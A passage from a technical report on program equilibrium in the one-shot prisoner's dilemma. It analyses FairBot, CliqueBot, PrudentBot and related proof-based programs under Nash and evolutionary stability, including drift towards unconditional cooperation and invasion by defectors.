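Every mixture of these types is an equilibrium, whatever their shares. Unexploitable programs always meet the second requirement, because no program earns 3 against them. FairBot and CIMCIC are both unexploitable and cooperate with each other when *k* is large, so a population of 60 per cent FairBot and 40 per cent CIMCIC is in equilibrium, and so is one with the shares reversed.

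Oesterheld proved that any two programs from FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot form a Nash equilibrium, provided that ε is small enough and PrudentBot's test tolerates it. The result for PrudentBot may hold only without a limit on proof length, because nobody knows whether a version with a limit cooperates with FairBot.

Two programs that each form an equilibrium with their own copies may not form one with each other. For example, FairBot and CliqueBot defect against each other and earn 1 each, but either player could earn 2 by switching to the other's program.

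A population of G-fair agents can all cooperate with each other without being a Nash equilibrium. Critch's theorem guarantees mutual cooperation among G-fair agents with high enough limits, but it doesn't restrict what a deviator can earn. For example, CooperateBot is G-fair, and in a population of CooperateBots everyone earns 2 while a lone DefectBot earns 3.

Even a few CooperateBots are enough to break the equilibrium. Take FairBot and add a line that makes it defect if the opponent's code is exactly CooperateBot's. The altered program still cooperates with FairBot when *k* is large, because FairBot can easily verify that the new line doesn't apply to it, and the usual argument from Löb's theorem covers the rest. If CooperateBots have share *y* and FairBots make up the remainder, the altered program earns

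3*y* + 2(1 − *y*) = 2 + *y*.

When 1 per cent of the population are CooperateBots, it earns 2.01 and the residents earn 2. So if players can choose any program, a mixture of FairBots and CooperateBots is never a Nash equilibrium.

### Fair agents that sometimes cooperate blindly

The ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates blindly with probability ε and otherwise copies a simulation of its opponent, is exploitable, so the proof needs a different step. Consider a mutant that cooperates with it with probability *q*. The simulation runs the mutant's code on the same input as the real game does, so it also produces cooperation with probability *q*. The resident therefore cooperates with probability

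ε + (1 − ε)*q*.

With the payoffs used here, a player's own cooperation always costs it 1, and the opponent's cooperation is always worth 2. Starting from 1 for mutual defection, the mutant earns

1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] − *q* = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*q*.

If ε is below one half, the mutant's payoff rises with *q*, its probability of cooperating with the resident, so it does best by always cooperating, which earns 2. If ε is exactly one half, every *q* earns 2. If ε is above one half, the mutant does best by always defecting. With ε at 0.05, a mutant earns 1.10 if it never cooperates, 1.55 if it cooperates half the time and 2 if it always cooperates. These results hold for every mutant that finishes running, however complicated, because *q* is the only thing about the mutant that affects its payoff.

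A population of ε-grounded FairBots is therefore an equilibrium for any ε above zero and up to one half. Oesterheld's limit is two thirds because that paper uses a game in which the opponent's cooperation adds 3 to a player's payoff instead of 2. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by *c* and the opponent's cooperation raises it by *b*, then ε must be at most 1 − *c*/*b*. The equilibrium is weak here too, since every program that always cooperates with the resident also earns 2.

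The result also depends on programs meeting in pairs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that in a three-player game each program would have to simulate two others, so each run would start 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. This average is more than one when ε is below one half, so the simulations may never end.

### Many other equilibria

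Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so showing that FairBots are in equilibrium doesn't show that a population will consist of them. Duclaux and colleagues prove that in any game, an equilibrium without randomisation survives when code becomes readable, because each player can submit a program that ignores its input and so can't be influenced.

Tennenholtz's theorem about the payoffs that can arise in program equilibrium is a folk theorem, meaning that it describes everything players can achieve in equilibrium. In the precise form that Cooper and colleagues give, the players randomise independently. If Row cooperates with probability *p* and Column with probability *q* in this game, Row earns 1 + 2*q* − *p* and Column earns 1 + 2*p* − *q*. Both must earn at least 1, so neither can cooperate more than twice as often as the other (*p* ≤ 2*q* and *q* ≤ 2*p*). Any pair of probabilities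 that meets this condition is possible in equilibrium.

This allows very unequal outcomes. Row might always cooperate while Column cooperates 60 per cent of the time, which gives Row a payoff of 1.2 and Column 2.4. Each program supports this outcome by checking that the opponent's code exactly matches the prescribed text and defecting if it doesn't. Row would get at most 1 by deviating.

Even populations running a single program can be in equilibrium at a continuum of payoffs. For example, a version of CliqueBot could cooperate with copies of itself with probability 0.3. Residents would then earn 1.3 and any deviator at most 1, so the equilibrium is strict, even though everyone would be better off in a population of FairBots.

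These constructions rely on comparing text, but many equilibria remain even when players are restricted to more robust programs. Cooper and colleagues showed this for programs that simulate each other. In one version, all programs receive the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats that count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, it moves at once. Otherwise it simulates every program in those earlier rounds and responds to the resulting history. Programs can then punish one another for simulated defections, which supports every achievable outcome that gives each player strictly more than its minimum.

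Without shared random numbers, simulation can't support every outcome in every game, but Cooper and colleagues still proved a folk theorem for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. The prisoner's dilemma used here is such a game, as the formulas for Row and Column show. Equilibrium therefore predicts very little about how much programs will cooperate, even when the programs don't depend on their opponents' exact text.

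### The equilibria of an eight-program library

If players can choose only from a short list of programs, a computer can find all the equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues did this in 2026 for a library of eight. Four are familiar: CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and CUPOD. The other four use simulation:

- TitForTatBot simulates its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move.
- DBot simulates its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite.
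- OBot cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects against opponents that cooperate with DefectBot. It cooperates with the rest if they cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent's move.

They used different payoffs from those above. Mutual cooperation pays 2 and defecting against a cooperator pays 3, as before, but mutual defection pays 0 and cooperating with a defector pays −1. Players could randomise over programs. The computer found 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points from which all the others can be built. They fall into three connected components.

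| Component | Extreme equilibria | Chance that both cooperate | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | 11/18 | 3/2 |
| Full defection | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In the partially cooperative equilibrium, both players choose CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6. The fully cooperative component has 16 corners because each player can use any of four strategies: FairBot alone, FairBot with CooperateBot, FairBot with TitForTatBot, or all three.

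FairBot has a probability of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and no other program appears in all of them. DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against TitForTatBot and FairBot, so CooperateBot's share can be at most 2/3 before DefectBot earns more than 2. OBot earns 2 against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot and 0 against FairBot. If CooperateBot's share is 2/3, TitForTatBot's can be at most 2/9 before OBot earns more than 2, which leaves at least 1/9 for FairBot.

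This minimum depends on the payoffs. In the game used elsewhere in this report, where mutual defection gives each player 1 and a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0, DefectBot limits CooperateBot's share to 1/2. OBot then limits TitForTatBot's share to 1/4, which leaves FairBot with at least 1/4. Defection is a milder punishment in this game, so deterring defection takes more FairBots.

These equilibria also depend on which programs are in the library. A mixture of just FairBot and CooperateBot can be an equilibrium here only because no program on the list is known to exploit CooperateBot and still get FairBot to cooperate. The altered FairBot described above would do both, so adding it would rule out every such mixture. Mixtures of FairBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot could still be equilibria as long as CooperateBot was at most twice as common as TitForTatBot, because TitForTatBot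 would simulate the altered program against CooperateBot, find that it defects, and defect against it. FairBot's special role also depends on the list, since it is the only one of the eight programs that cooperates with itself and that no other member exploits. When Duclaux and colleagues expanded the library to twelve programs, including CIMCIC, they found 69 extreme equilibria, still in three components. CIMCIC can then support full cooperation without any FairBots, since it also cooperates with itself and cannot be exploited.

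The list of 21 equilibria depends on two unsettled outcomes, those of FairBot against DBot and against EBot. The list is correct if FairBot has no short enough proof that either program cooperates with it, and therefore exploits both. If FairBot does have such proofs, it cooperates with both, and there are two more partially cooperative equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues describe the fully cooperative component as unchanged in this case, but their payoffs imply that it shrinks. DBot would earn 2 from FairBot and 3 from CooperateBot, so no mixture of only FairBot and CooperateBot would remain an equilibrium. FairBot's minimum share would still be 1/9.

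### Whether Nash play already requires transparency

When a game has many equilibria, players need a way to know which one the others will play. Critch and colleagues use this problem to defend the assumption that agents can read each other. They quote the economist Hervé Moulin's remark that "Nash equilibria are self-fulfilling prophecies." Each player has a reason to follow the equilibrium only if it expects the others to follow it.

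Suppose a mediator recommends an equilibrium for a game that the players will play only once. If Row doubts that Column will follow the recommendation, Row may choose a safer move. Column may anticipate this and change its move too, and these adjustments need not lead back to the recommendation. If the players do end up with accurate expectations, they must have learned a good deal about each other. Critch and colleagues argue that players who can learn this much through discussion or inspection could often use the same means to reveal programs or commitments, and so reach better outcomes than the original game allows. They consider this possible for institutions and self-modifying software, because both can change their internal rules and may be able to show others that they have done so.

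The argument is most convincing for games with several equilibria and least convincing for the prisoner's dilemma. There, defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so Row can play its part of the only Nash equilibrium without knowing anything about Column.

Verifying a program also requires more than predicting a move. To play a Nash equilibrium, Row needs only an accurate forecast of Column's move, which a long record of Column's past behaviour might provide. FairBot needs a proof about Column's current program, and a record of cooperation can't supply one because Column might have replaced its program since the last game.

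A population can reach the Nash equilibrium of the original game without transparency or even forecasts. DefectBots replace CooperateBots because they earn more, although neither program has any expectations about its opponent. Reaching the equilibrium is therefore no evidence that the population's members could read each other's code. LaVictoire and colleagues defend the transparency assumption more modestly. They acknowledge that access to an opponent's source code would be unusual even among artificial agents. But agents normally have some information about each other, and LaVictoire and colleagues treat full access as a limiting case from which to start studying the effects of such information.

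## Evolutionary stability and drift towards unconditional cooperation

A population of FairBots is in equilibrium, but a mutant that does as well as the residents can still survive, multiply by chance and start to play against its own copies. Evolutionary game theory has several stricter definitions of stability that account for these games, and FairBot satisfies only some of them.

### Evolutionarily stable strategies

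The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, in 1973. Suppose that a small share *m* of the population runs a mutant program *M* and everyone else runs the resident program *R*. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, defines *R* as evolutionarily stable against *M* if, for every small enough *m*,

(1 − *m*)*u*(*R*, *R*) + *m* *u*(*R*, *M*) > (1 − *m*)*u*(*M*, *R*) + *m* *u*(*M*, *M*).

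The left side is the residents' average payoff and the right side is the mutants'. *R* is an ESS if this holds for every other program *M*. When *m* is tiny, nearly all matches are against residents, so matches against mutants matter only as a tie-breaker. This gives Maynard Smith's two conditions, one of which must hold for each mutant:

- *u*(*R*, *R*) > *u*(*M*, *R*), so the residents do better against residents.
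- *u*(*R*, *R*) = *u*(*M*, *R*) and *u*(*R*, *M*) > *u*(*M*, *M*), so the two tie against residents but the residents do better against mutants.

CliqueBot is an ESS because it earns 2 against its own copies, while any program with different text earns at most 1 against it. It resists any mutant that makes up less than half the population, because no mutant can do better than a rival version of CliqueBot, which declines below that share.

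CooperateBot isn't an ESS, because DefectBot earns 3 against it and another CooperateBot earns only 2.

FairBot's stability against some mutants depends on the tie-breaker. Suppose a mutant cooperates with everyone except exact copies of itself. FairBot can prove that this program will cooperate with it, so the mutant earns 2 against FairBot, just as a resident would. But two of these mutants defect against each other and earn 1 each, while FairBot earns 2 against the mutant, so selection removes the mutant.

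FairBot is not an ESS, because the tie-breaker doesn't remove CooperateBot. Each bot earns 2 against the other and 2 against its own kind, so both sides of the inequality equal 2 for any *m*.

FairBot is vulnerable to drift towards unconditional cooperation because it cooperates with programs whose code differs from its own. Unlike CliqueBot, it keeps cooperating with a version of itself that has changed harmlessly, such as one with a faster proof search. But it also cooperates with a version that has lost the ability to defect, which does just as well as FairBot until a defector arrives.

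### Neutral stability

A strategy is neutrally stable if no rare mutant outperforms it, though some may do equally well. The definition is the same as for an ESS, except that residents may also tie with mutants in the tie-breaker.

FairBot is neutrally stable among deterministic programs when its limit on proof length is large enough for two FairBots to cooperate. Because FairBot is unexploitable, a mutant can earn 2 against it only through mutual cooperation, which also earns FairBot 2. Two copies of such a mutant read the same text and make the same move, so each earns either 2 or 1, never more than FairBot earns against the mutant. A mutant that does not reach mutual cooperation with FairBot earns at most 1 against it and falls behind while it is rare.

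Randomising doesn't help a mutant. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, so it defects against any program that might defect. The two payoffs in a match also never add up to more than 4, so no program can average more than 2 against its own copies.

A strategy can be in equilibrium without being neutrally stable. For example, the ε-grounded FairBot is in equilibrium when ε, its chance of cooperating blindly, is exactly one half. DefectBot then earns 2 against it, the same as a resident does. But DefectBot earns 1 against its own copies, while the ε-grounded FairBot earns only 0.5 against DefectBot, so DefectBots can invade at this value of ε, though not at smaller ones.

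*Does Neutral Stability Imply Lyapunov Stability?* (Bomze and Weibull, 1995) shows that, under the replicator equation with pairwise meetings, a population that starts close enough to a neutrally stable strategy stays close to it. It need not return to that strategy, though it would return to an ESS. If 1 per cent of a FairBot population turns into CooperateBots, their share stays at 1 per cent forever under this equation. But the equation describes an infinite population without chance events. In a finite population, some programs leave more copies than others by luck, and these small random changes can add up.

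### Indirect invasion

In an indirect invasion, a neutral mutant, which has no advantage of its own, spreads by chance and makes the population vulnerable to another mutant that could not have invaded before. Some populations are open to this and others are not. *Robustness against indirect invasions* (van Veelen, 2012) defines a strategy as robust if no sequence of one or more neutral mutants can lead to such an invasion.

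An evolutionarily stable set extends the idea of an ESS to a group of strategies. Members of the group may replace one another by chance, but selection acts against every strategy outside it. Van Veelen proved that a strategy is robust against indirect invasions exactly when it and all the strategies reachable from it through successive neutral mutations form such a set. Under the replicator equation, a population near the set moves back towards it, though not necessarily to the member where it started.

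CliqueBot has no neutral mutants, so it forms an evolutionarily stable set by itself. FairBot can't belong to any such set. The set would also have to include CooperateBot, because CooperateBot and FairBot earn the same payoffs in a population of only those two, but DefectBot can invade CooperateBot directly.

| Resident | Nash equilibrium | Neutrally stable | Robust against indirect invasions | ESS |
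|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FairBot | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| DefectBot | Yes | No | No | No |
| CooperateBot | No | No | No | No |

DefectBot isn't neutrally stable because a few identical CliqueBots can invade it.

### From FairBot to CooperateBot to DefectBot

In a population of only FairBots and CooperateBots, every match ends in mutual cooperation and every agent earns 2. Selection therefore favors neither type, and the share of CooperateBots changes only by chance.

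Suppose that one DefectBot enters when FairBots have share *x* and CooperateBots have share 1 − *x*. It earns 1 from each FairBot and 3 from each CooperateBot, so its average is

*x* + 3(1 − *x*) = 3 − 2*x*.

DefectBot earns more than 2 when *x* is below one half, so it can invade once FairBots are in the minority. It earns 1.4 when FairBots make up 80 per cent of the population and 2.4 when they make up 30 per cent.

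The threshold for other payoffs follows in the same way. Let *T* be the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation and *P* for mutual defection. A rare DefectBot earns *xP* + (1 − *x*)*T*, which is more than *R* when

*x* < (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The numerator is what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating with it. The denominator is how much less DefectBot earns from a FairBot than from a CooperateBot. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by *c* and raises the other player's by *b*, the threshold is *c*/*b*. In a game with payoffs of 4, 3 and 1 for *T*, *R* and *P*, FairBots can keep DefectBots out if they make up just over a third of the population.

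DefectBot can invade only once CooperateBots pass a threshold, whereas a FairBot altered to defect against CooperateBot's exact text gains as soon as any CooperateBots are present. This is also an indirect invasion, but the altered program cooperates with FairBots and its own copies, so cooperation survives while the CooperateBots disappear. A CooperateBot with an added comment would escape this check, though not PrudentBot's broader one.

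It is tempting to conclude that DefectBots take over once FairBots fall below the threshold. The replicator equation gives a different result if these three programs are the only ones present and reading code costs nothing. Let FairBots, CooperateBots and DefectBots have shares *x*, *y* and *z*. Their average payoffs are:

- FairBot: 2*x* + 2*y* + *z* = 2 − *z*
- CooperateBot: 2*x* + 2*y* = 2 − 2*z*
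- DefectBot: *x* + 3*y* + *z* = 1 + 2*y*

FairBots earn *z* more than CooperateBots, so they gain on CooperateBots whenever DefectBots are present. DefectBots earn *y* − *x* more than FairBots, so they gain on FairBots only while CooperateBots outnumber FairBots. As DefectBots spread, they reduce the share of CooperateBots, the only programs they can exploit, and eventually FairBots outnumber CooperateBots again.

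FairBots' share never falls while this happens, because the population's average payoff is 2 − *z* − *xz*, which is *xz* below what FairBots earn. The average drops quickly because, compared with mutual cooperation, a defector who meets a CooperateBot gains 1 and the CooperateBot loses 2.

Suppose that FairBots have drifted down to 40 per cent, CooperateBots make up almost all the rest, and a very small number of DefectBots enter. The DefectBots grow to just under 5 per cent and then die out, leaving about 62 per cent FairBots and 38 per cent CooperateBots. If FairBots start at 10 per cent instead, DefectBots reach about 81 per cent and the average payoff falls to about 1.06. But FairBots have risen to 16 per cent by then, and they eventually make up more than 99 per cent of the population.

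Defection can therefore break out when FairBots fall below half of the population, but it lasts only if chance eliminates the FairBots. After each outbreak, drift towards CooperateBots can begin again.

### The same problem in the repeated game

The path through unconditional cooperation is well known from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet each round and can see each other's past moves but not each other's code. After each round, the game continues with probability δ. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move.

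The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that reciprocal strategies such as tit-for-tat are evolutionarily stable. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, rejected this for every pure strategy (one that isn't a random mixture of others). Tit-for-tat has the same problem as FairBot. When it meets an unconditional cooperator, both cooperate in every round, so tit-for-tat can't tell that its opponent would never retaliate.

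The repeated game has no ESS, but it has many neutrally stable strategies. In *In and out of equilibrium I*, García and van Veelen (2016) found that when the game is likely enough to continue, every equilibrium has a path out through neutral mutants, so no strategy is robust against indirect invasions.

García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this prediction with simulated populations. The strategies were machines whose current state determined their next move, with no limit on the number of states. Mutations could add or delete a state, change the move it produced, or change which state came next. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, δ was 0.75, and each individual had a one in 10,000 chance of mutating per generation.

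Average payoffs in these populations rose and fell as cooperation spread and collapsed. García and van Veelen also wrote an algorithm that finds the best reply to any machine, which let them check whether a common strategy was in equilibrium. Large populations spent almost all their time in equilibria, moving from one to another. In García and van Veelen's earlier work, indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 per cent of these moves in populations larger than 500, and up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000.

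With the payoffs and δ from these simulations, a little algebra shows how similar tit-for-tat and FairBot are:

| | Tit-for-tat | FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| Share below which unconditional defectors can invade a mixture with unconditional cooperators | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| Share needed to grow in a population of unconditional defectors | More than 1/6 | Any share above zero |

Tit-for-tat does worse on both measures because it cooperates in the first round, before it has any information about its opponent, whereas FairBot reads its opponent before it moves. Tit-for-tat's threshold against defectors is (*T* − *R*)/(δ(*T* − *P*)), which approaches FairBot's as δ approaches 1 and the first round matters less.

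This difference has large consequences after cooperation collapses. A few tit-for-tat players can't spread among defectors, so cooperation may also need an indirect invasion to return. In one example from García and van Veelen, a version of tit-for-tat that defects in the first round spreads by chance among defectors, because the two strategies behave identically towards each other. Once it is common, a strategy that cooperates for two rounds before copying its opponent can invade. FairBots don't need this intermediate step, at least if searching for proofs doesn't lower their payoffs.

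Boyd and Lorberbaum's result doesn't hold in general for programs that read each other, since CliqueBot is an ESS. CliqueBot can react to a difference in an opponent's text before either player has moved, whereas a strategy in the repeated game responds only to past moves and so can't react to a difference that has never affected anyone's behaviour. The result does hold for programs that respond only to what they can prove about an opponent's behaviour. Barasz and colleagues' analysis implies that a copy of such a program with an added comment always ties with the original.

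García and van Veelen conclude that instability is unavoidable however strategies are represented and however sophisticated they are, and they expect this to hold even for strategies that a general-purpose computer could run. Their claim concerns strategies that choose the next move from the history of past moves. CliqueBot is simple, but it escapes this instability because it has access to its opponent's code. FairBot is far more sophisticated, but it uses the code only to predict behaviour, and it remains open to the same kind of indirect invasion as tit-for-tat.

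*The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2014) offers a more optimistic view of the repeated game by using a weaker criterion than evolutionary stability. Because an ESS rarely exists, it requires only that a strategy be evolutionarily robust, meaning that selection favours no rare mutant against it. When selection is strong, this is the same as being a Nash equilibrium, so FairBot qualifies. When selection is weak, chance matters more, and a strategy is robust if no single mutant has a better than 1/*N* chance of taking over a population of *N*, which is the chance it would have if selection made no difference. FairBot is robust in this case too, and CooperateBot's chance of replacing it is exactly 1/*N*.

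Robustness doesn't guarantee that a strategy lasts. Stewart and Plotkin give the example of "equalizers", which ensure that every opponent earns the same payoff against them. They are robust because no mutant has an advantage, but for the same reason they don't keep any mutant out. Simulated populations spent less than 0.01 per cent of their time using equalizers.

Robust strategies that cooperate with themselves do much better, and they dominate populations when the payoffs are fixed. Stewart and Plotkin worked out exactly which strategies are robust among those that remember only the previous round. Their formula implies that about 71 per cent of the strategies that cooperate with themselves are robust when cooperation costs 1 and gives the other player 3, and about 46 per cent when the benefit is only 2. A population that drifts among cooperative strategies can therefore spend much of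 its time using strategies that still punish defectors.

FairBot's neutral mutants include every program that FairBot can prove will cooperate with it. Some of these mutants defect against defectors and some don't, and the danger depends on how often each kind appears. Nobody has percentages like Stewart and Plotkin's for programs, and they would depend on how mutations change the code.

Stewart and Plotkin also let the payoffs evolve, in populations of 100 that started with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. Mutations that raised the benefit of cooperation by 1.25 also raised the cost by 1. Cooperators at first gained from the higher benefit, but the ratio of benefit to cost fell, and defection took over. The same change would weaken FairBots, because their threshold, cost divided by benefit, would rise from one third towards four fifths as both grew.

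### Whether FairBot's instability matters

In the online discussion after Barasz and colleagues announced their paper in 2013, one commenter argued that FairBots "cooperate too much". A FairBot population would accumulate mutations until CooperateBots became common, and DefectBots would then spread by exploiting them. CliqueBots would prevent this accumulation by punishing any deviation immediately. The commenter expected FairBot populations to end in mutual defection unless they happened to turn into a clique first, and thought PrudentBots could decay the same way by first turning into FairBots.

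Another participant asked why CliqueBots should handle uncertainty better than FairBots, and whether any fix for one would also work for the other. The commenter replied by describing a broader version of CliqueBot, which accepts any program it can recognise as equivalent to itself, even if the text differs. Such programs could replace one another within the clique, but the clique as a whole would be stable.

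In van Veelen's terms, this broader clique is an evolutionarily stable set. Its members tolerate variation safely because every program they accept also rejects outsiders, whereas FairBot also accepts programs that cooperate with outsiders. However, the members need a reliable test of equivalence, and they defect against programs that behave well but fail it.

The commenter is right that FairBots can drift and CliqueBots can't, but the argument that FairBots end in mutual defection is weaker, because DefectBots aren't neutrally stable and any surviving FairBots would outperform them. Cliques can also preserve bad arrangements as well as good ones. For example, a CliqueBot that cooperates with its own copies only 30 per cent of the time is evolutionarily stable too.

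FairBot's defenders can also point out that CooperateBots are neutral only when no defectors are present. If mutation keeps producing DefectBots, even a few will exploit CooperateBots but not FairBots, so selection will work against CooperateBots.

How well this works depends on how often each kind of mutant appears. Suppose that in each unit of time a small fraction μ of FairBots turn into CooperateBots and a small fraction ν of all programs turn into DefectBots. DefectBots earn *x* − *y* less than FairBots, which is about 1 − 2*y* when DefectBots are rare, so their share settles at about

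*z* = ν/(1 − 2*y*).

FairBots have an advantage of *z* over CooperateBots. This balances the supply of new CooperateBots when *z* = μ/*y*. Setting the two expressions for *z* equal gives

*y* = μ/(2μ + ν).

If both kinds of mutant appear equally often, CooperateBots settle at one third of the population. If DefectBots appear ten times as often as CooperateBots, CooperateBots settle at about 8 per cent, and if DefectBots appear a tenth as often, at about 48 per cent. CooperateBots never reach half in this model, because the closer they get, the more slowly DefectBots die out and the more damage those DefectBots do. A steady supply of DefectBots therefore protects FairBots in a very large population, although CooperateBots may remain common.

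### Finite populations and mutation rates

The protection is weaker in a small population because DefectBots are often absent. If 1,000 programs each have a one in 10,000 chance per generation of turning into a DefectBot, a new one appears only about once every ten generations and usually dies out quickly if FairBots are common. As a rule of thumb, selection outweighs chance only when the payoff advantage multiplied by the population size is well above 1. FairBots' average advantage over CooperateBots would be about 0.0001 while CooperateBots were rare, so the product would be only 0.1. In a population of a million with the same mutation rate, the product would be 100.

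When DefectBots are absent, the number of CooperateBots is as likely to rise as to fall. The descendants of a single CooperateBot reach half of a population of *N* with probability 2/*N* and take it over with probability 1/*N*. In a larger population, each mutant is less likely to succeed but more mutants arise, so successful lineages begin equally often at any population size. If each FairBot has a one in 10,000 chance per generation of turning into a CooperateBot, a lineage that will reach half the population begins about once every 5,000 generations, and one that will take over begins about once every 10,000. These lineages take longer to spread in a larger population.

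If DefectBots arrive while some FairBots remain, they will usually spread only temporarily, though a handful of FairBots could easily die out by chance. If the FairBots have disappeared, DefectBots replace the CooperateBots, and fair agents can return only through new mutations.

Cliques are much harder to replace. In Stewart and Plotkin's model of evolution, individuals compare total payoffs and tend to copy those who earn more. By their formula, a single CooperateBot among nine FairBots has a one in ten chance of taking over. A single CliqueBot with an added comment, among nine of the original version, has a chance of about one in a billion when the strength of selection is 1 and about one in 40 when it is 0.1, so an equally good rival can replace even a clique if selection is weak enough.

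The kind of mutation matters as well as the rate. Changing FairBot's default move from "defect" to "cooperate" produces an unconditional cooperator, and changing its response to a proof from "cooperate" to "defect" produces an unconditional defector. Both are one-word edits, so if mutations are random changes to the code, there is no obvious reason to expect unconditional cooperators to be rarer than unconditional defectors. The mix could be quite different if the mutants were programs that people had written and tested.

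Some biologists doubt that neutral mutants deserve this much attention. André's *Evolutionary parsimony* leaves them out of its model of how populations reach equilibrium, allowing a mutant to spread only if it does strictly better against the residents, because exact ties hardly ever occur in living things, where almost any change affects survival or reproduction. Under this rule, a population of FairBots would never change, because no program earns more than 2 against them.

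The objection is weaker for programs. Two programs that make the same moves earn exactly the same payoffs from the game, so ties are common. FairBot and CooperateBot tie when no defectors are present, but CooperateBot would do better if searching for proofs reduced FairBot's overall payoff at all.

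## The cost of reading others, and the role of PrudentBot

If searching for proofs lowers an agent's payoff even slightly, the share of CooperateBots in a cooperative population grows steadily instead of drifting at random, and DefectBots can then exploit them. PrudentBot could limit the spread of CooperateBots, because it defects against them while cooperating with FairBots. But PrudentBot searches more than FairBot, so searching lowers its payoff more.

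### How PrudentBot works

Barasz and colleagues gave PrudentBot two searches, and it cooperates only if both succeed. One looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot. The other looks for a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. Write PB and DB for the two programs and ⊥ for a contradiction. PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent *X* exactly when

□(*X*(PB) = C) and □(¬□⊥ → *X*(DB) = D).

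The expression ¬□⊥ means that the proof system S is consistent. The second search may assume this, although S can't prove it.

| Opponent | Proof that it cooperates with PrudentBot | Proof that it defects against DefectBot | PrudentBot's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Yes | No | Defects |
| DefectBot | No | Yes | Defects |
| FairBot | Yes | Yes | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Yes | Yes | Cooperates |

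PrudentBot needs the extra assumption to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If S were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that FairBot's search fails requires assuming that S is consistent. Without this assumption, PrudentBot also couldn't prove that a copy of itself defects against DefectBot, and two PrudentBots would defect against each other.

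Once PrudentBot has this proof about FairBot, its move depends only on whether it can prove that FairBot cooperates with it. FairBot's move likewise depends on whether it can prove that PrudentBot cooperates with it. This is the same loop as between two FairBots, and Löb's theorem again implies that both cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues proved that PrudentBot needs to test its opponent against a third program. Their result concerns modal agents, the programs whose moves depend only on what they can prove about their opponents' behaviour. If a modal agent consults no third program and provably cooperates with FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot. In a match with such an agent, FairBot and CooperateBot are indistinguishable, because S proves that both cooperate and they differ only in how they treat other programs.

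PrudentBot also defects against some programs that never exploit anyone, such as the one in *Is there only one FairBot?* that cooperates if S proves that S proves its opponent cooperates. To prove that this program defects against DefectBot, the strengthened system (S plus the assumption that S is consistent) would have to prove its own consistency, which it can't do. Barasz and colleagues note that PrudentBot could run its second search in a much stronger system, which would let it cooperate with more programs at no risk.

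Some readers saw FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot as a virtue. Barasz and colleagues answered with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect their friends. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it won't. This is formally a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus is a CooperateBot, yet nobody would infect their friends to repay it. Many things that take no account of what others will do are CooperateBots in this sense. A commenter suggested another reason to defect against CooperateBot, which matters more in a population, namely that defecting punishes it for cooperating with DefectBot.

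### TrollBots, and why no program is best everywhere

If reasoning is free, PrudentBot earns at least as much as FairBot against each of the four programs in the table. It doesn't do so against every program, and no program could, because for any program *X*, another program can cooperate with every program except *X*. Barasz and colleagues showed that even among modal agents, unless two agents treat every modal agent identically, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

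Their example, TrollBot, cooperates only with programs that it can prove cooperate with DefectBot. FairBot, PrudentBot and DefectBot each earn 1 against it, while CooperateBot, the most naive of the four, earns 2 and so does best in a population of TrollBots.

Duclaux and colleagues wrote a more targeted version, which defects against FairBot's exact code and cooperates with everyone else. Suppose a share *t* of the population are these TrollBots and the rest are FairBots. A FairBot earns 2 − *t*, while a lone CooperateBot earns 2. A TrollBot earns only 1 + *t* because it loses cooperation with every FairBot it meets. The TrollBots' share therefore shrinks unless it is already more than half.

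They can do more harm when defectors are also present. When Duclaux and colleagues added this TrollBot and a similar one aimed at CUPOD to their library of eight programs, the share of 1,000 simulated populations that reached full cooperation fell from 100 to 97.5 per cent. The TrollBot cooperates with DefectBot, which earns 3 in that study, and defects against FairBot, which earns 0. After they also added CIMCIC and its mirror image, every population reached full cooperation again. CIMCIC plays the same way as FairBot against the original eight programs, but its code is different, so the TrollBot doesn't defect against it, and this makes a mixture of fair designs harder to target than a single one.

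Barasz and colleagues doubted that anything like TrollBot would arise naturally, and they thought PrudentBot was good enough against the modal agents it was likely to meet. But TitForTatBot, a much less contrived program in the 2026 study's library, punishes PrudentBot. It copies the move its opponent makes against CooperateBot. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot defects against PrudentBot, which then earns 1 where FairBot would earn 2.

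There are also programs that require deeper and deeper reasoning from agents seeking their cooperation. According to Barasz and colleagues, any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with the programs that require the deepest reasoning. An agent can gain partners by reasoning more deeply, but this is worthwhile only if the reasoning takes little enough computation.

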